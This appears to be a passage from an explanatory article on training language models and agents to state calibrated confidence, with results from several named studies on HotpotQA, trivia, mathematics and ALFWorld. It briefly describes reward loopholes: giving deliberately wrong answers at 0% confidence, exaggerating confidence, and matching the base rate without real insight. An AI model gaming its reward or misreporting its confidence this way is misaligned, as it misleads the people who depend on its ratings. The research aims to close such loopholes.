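If a model's chance of being right (p) is above 50%, its expected penalty keeps falling as its stated confidence (q) rises. A model with a 60% chance of being right would therefore do best by stating 100%.

The squared-error penalty has a loophole when training can also change the answers. Its second term, p(1 − p), is zero for an answer that is certain to be wrong. A model could avoid all penalties by giving absurd answers with 0% confidence. Damani and colleagues close the loophole by adding a point for a correct answer:

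reward = y − (q − y)²

where y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The expected reward is p² − (q − p)². An honest rating makes the second term zero and leaves p², which grows with the chance of being right, so the model does best by giving its best answer and rating it honestly.

Adding a point for correctness does not work with the logarithmic score, another proper scoring rule, which gives log q for a right answer and log(1 − q) for a wrong one. An honest answer with a 50% chance of being right would then earn −0.19 on average, less than the zero earned by a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence.

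### Training on questions with known answers

Damani and colleagues used this reward to train Qwen2.5 7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, each of which comes with several paragraphs and requires combining information from them. They removed one or both of the relevant paragraphs from two thirds of the questions so that the model would often have good reason to doubt its answer. The model wrote its reasoning and answer, then an analysis of its uncertainty, then a rating.

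The table compares this model with the base model and with the model trained on right-or-wrong rewards. It also includes a classifier, a separate language model trained to predict whether the right-or-wrong model's answers were correct. The unfamiliar questions came from six other sets, including ones on trivia, science and mathematics.

| Source of the ratings | HotpotQA, correct | HotpotQA, ECE | HotpotQA, AUROC | Unfamiliar, correct | Unfamiliar, ECE | Unfamiliar, AUROC |
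|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 40% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 63% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 54% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Separate classifier | 63% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 54% | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| Reward with squared-error penalty | 62% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

The new reward improved both calibration and discrimination and barely reduced accuracy. But much of the improvement on HotpotQA came from learning the base rate. Rating every answer at 62% would have given a Brier score of 0.24, compared with 0.21 for the model trained with the new reward and 0.37 for the model trained with the right-or-wrong reward.

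On unfamiliar questions, the model's ratings separated its better answers from its worse ones almost as well as on HotpotQA, but the level of the ratings no longer matched its success rate, and ECE rose from 0.03 to 0.21. Ma and colleagues' fitted corrections also had difficulty with a change of level.

Training on mathematics gave weaker results. Accuracy again stayed about the same, at 73%. AUROC was 0.67, up from 0.47 for the model trained with the right-or-wrong reward, but the separate classifier reached 0.78. The trained model matched the classifier only when it was first trained on 500 worked examples of how to analyse uncertainty. After that extra training, however, its accuracy on unfamiliar questions was 44%, compared with 53% for the model trained with the right-or-wrong reward.

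Damani and colleagues also tested how much the written analysis contributed. Asking the model trained with the right-or-wrong reward to write one reduced its ECE on HotpotQA only from 0.37 to 0.34. The model trained with the new reward had an ECE of 0.09 even without the analysis, so most of the improvement came from the reward.

Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues (2025), in *Rewarding Doubt*, used the logarithmic score and avoided the loophole differently. The model gave its answer first, the training treated that answer as fixed, and the reward applied only to the rating. They trained Llama 3 8B on trivia questions and tested it on two other sets as well.

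| Questions | ECE, before and after | AUROC, before and after | Correct, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA, used for training | 0.35 → 0.02 | 0.59 → 0.86 | 63% → 63% |
| MedQA, medical questions | 0.45 → 0.11 | 0.51 → 0.66 | 51% → 52% |
| CommonsenseQA, everyday reasoning | 0.28 → 0.29 | 0.54 → 0.64 | 69% → 72% |

Shifting every rating by the same amount could not have produced the gain on trivia. Before training, nearly all ratings were 8 or above on a 0-to-10 scale, and afterwards they covered a much wider range. Much of the information needed to rate the answers was probably already in the model. A simple classifier reading the model's internal activity separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.82, as did a method that compared several sampled answers. The training seems to have taught the model to use such information when it gives a rating.

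The method also worked on three other models, raising AUROC on trivia from about 0.6 to between 0.86 and 0.91. On CommonsenseQA, discrimination improved but calibration did not, which is further evidence that the level of the ratings carries over less well than their order.

*ConfTuner* applies the squared-error penalty directly to the probabilities of the possible ratings, without reinforcement learning. If the model gives the rating i% a probability of wᵢ, the penalty is

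Σ wᵢ (y − i/100)²

added up over all the numbers from 0 to 100. The expected penalty is smallest when the model puts all its probability on the number closest to its true chance of being right. Training took only 2,000 questions and four minutes on four graphics processors.

The table shows averages over five sets of questions, only one of which resembled the training questions.

| Model | ECE, before and after | AUROC, before and after | Correct, before and after |
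|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.28 → 0.11 | 0.59 → 0.67 | 60% → 57% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.38 → 0.29 | 0.62 → 0.69 | 57% → 56% |
| Ministral 8B | 0.44 → 0.19 | 0.52 → 0.68 | 54% → 53% |

Llama's accuracy fell on all five sets, although the paper calls the accuracy comparable. The gains also depended on the subject of the training questions. Llama's ECE on HotpotQA was 0.04 after training on HotpotQA and 0.23 after training on mathematics problems.

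The trained Llama also rated answers by GPT-4o, a much stronger model. Its ratings were better calibrated than GPT-4o's ratings of its own answers (average ECE of 0.10 versus 0.16) and better at separating correct answers from incorrect ones (AUROC of 0.63 versus 0.59). As with forecasts of a model's behaviour, an outside predictor with outcome data did at least as well as the model itself.

### Training agents to predict their own failure

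Agents are harder to train this way because a step that looks right may belong to an attempt that fails. *The Confidence Dichotomy* (2026) found that the effect of tools on calibration depends on the kind of tool. Neither prompting nor standard reinforcement learning removed the difference, so the paper proposes training agents for accuracy and reliable confidence together.

Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, trained Qwen2.5 7B to estimate its chance of completing household tasks in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation. The model tried each training task six times and, with every action, stated the chance that the attempt would eventually succeed. Each of these ratings was scored by its squared error against the final result of the attempt, and the reward combined this score with success at the task.

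Hathidara tried four versions of the reward, each in a single training run. The table shows the range of their results on new tasks.

| Measure | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks solved | 20% | 19–20% |
| Average rating, all steps | 48% | 8–16% |
| ECE, all steps | 0.42 | 0.05–0.12 |
| AUROC, first three steps | 0.69 | 0.74–0.79 |
| AUROC between different tasks, first three steps | 0.83 | 0.85–0.90 |
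| AUROC between attempts at the same task, first three steps | 0.61 | 0.59–0.66 |

The agent could have achieved this drop in ECE without learning anything about individual tasks. Only about 6% of the steps belonged to successful attempts, partly because failed attempts take more steps. Rating every step at 6% would have given an ECE near zero and a Brier score of 0.054. The trained agents' Brier scores were between 0.044 and 0.054, which is at best slightly better.

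The AUROC for the first three steps is better evidence of a real improvement. A control agent, whose reward for ratings depended only on their format, had an AUROC of 0.71 and was as badly calibrated as before. Among the 10% of early steps with the highest ratings, the share that led to success rose from 49% to between 56% and 66%. Looking only at early steps matters because, over whole attempts, counting the steps taken so far predicted failure better than the agent's ratings did.

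The gain seems to come from earlier recognition of hard tasks. In a small test, the agent gave every task a rating of 50% at the first step before training. After training, it could distinguish somewhat at the first step between tasks it would solve and tasks it wouldn't. It did not become measurably better at telling a good attempt from a bad one at the same task, although only 15 to 20 tasks had both kinds of attempt. Such ratings can help a developer decide which tasks to give to a person, but not which of several attempts to keep.

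In TextWorld, a text-based adventure game, training also improved discrimination between attempts at the same task, by 0.07 over the first three steps. The share of tasks solved rose from 15% to 26%. A third live test, in a simulated online shop, had too few successes to be informative. Hathidara trained a new agent for each environment, so these results don't show whether an agent trained in one would give good ratings in another.

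The choice of penalty made little difference to discrimination. On recorded attempts from the shop, training with any of six kinds of reward for ratings gave AUROCs between 0.82 and 0.88, compared with 0.56 for training without one. The plain distance penalty, which encourages exaggeration, reached 0.84. AUROC doesn't measure calibration, so this result doesn't show that the penalty is safe for calibration.

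### Judgements without outcomes

Recalibration and training with scoring rules both need outcomes. Leng and colleagues' method uses people's preferences instead of answer keys, but people can prefer a wrong answer that sounds good. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) notes that outcomes are often missing partway through an agent's task. Hathidara solved this by labeling every step with the result of the whole attempt, which is possible only if the attempt has a clear result.

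Outcome data is scarcest for the judgements where errors matter most, such as whether an agent's action is safe. The experiments by Damani, Bani-Harouni, Hathidara and their colleagues all used questions with an answer key or simulated tasks with a definite end, and none trained models to rate safety.

Errors in the outcome data also carry over into the ratings. If the tests for a coding task reject many correct patches, a model trained on those tests learns to predict whether a patch will pass. Its ratings will look well calibrated on the benchmark but be too low for the real work. Tests that accept wrong patches would train the model to be overconfident.

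A developer could train a model on tasks that are easy to check and use its ratings on tasks that aren't. The tests on unfamiliar questions give some reason to trust the order of such ratings, though even those questions were of a kind with known answers. They give much less reason to trust the level. A model whose 60% ratings are accurate on one set of questions may give the same rating on another set where it is right a third of the time, and nobody can detect the error without outcomes from the second set.
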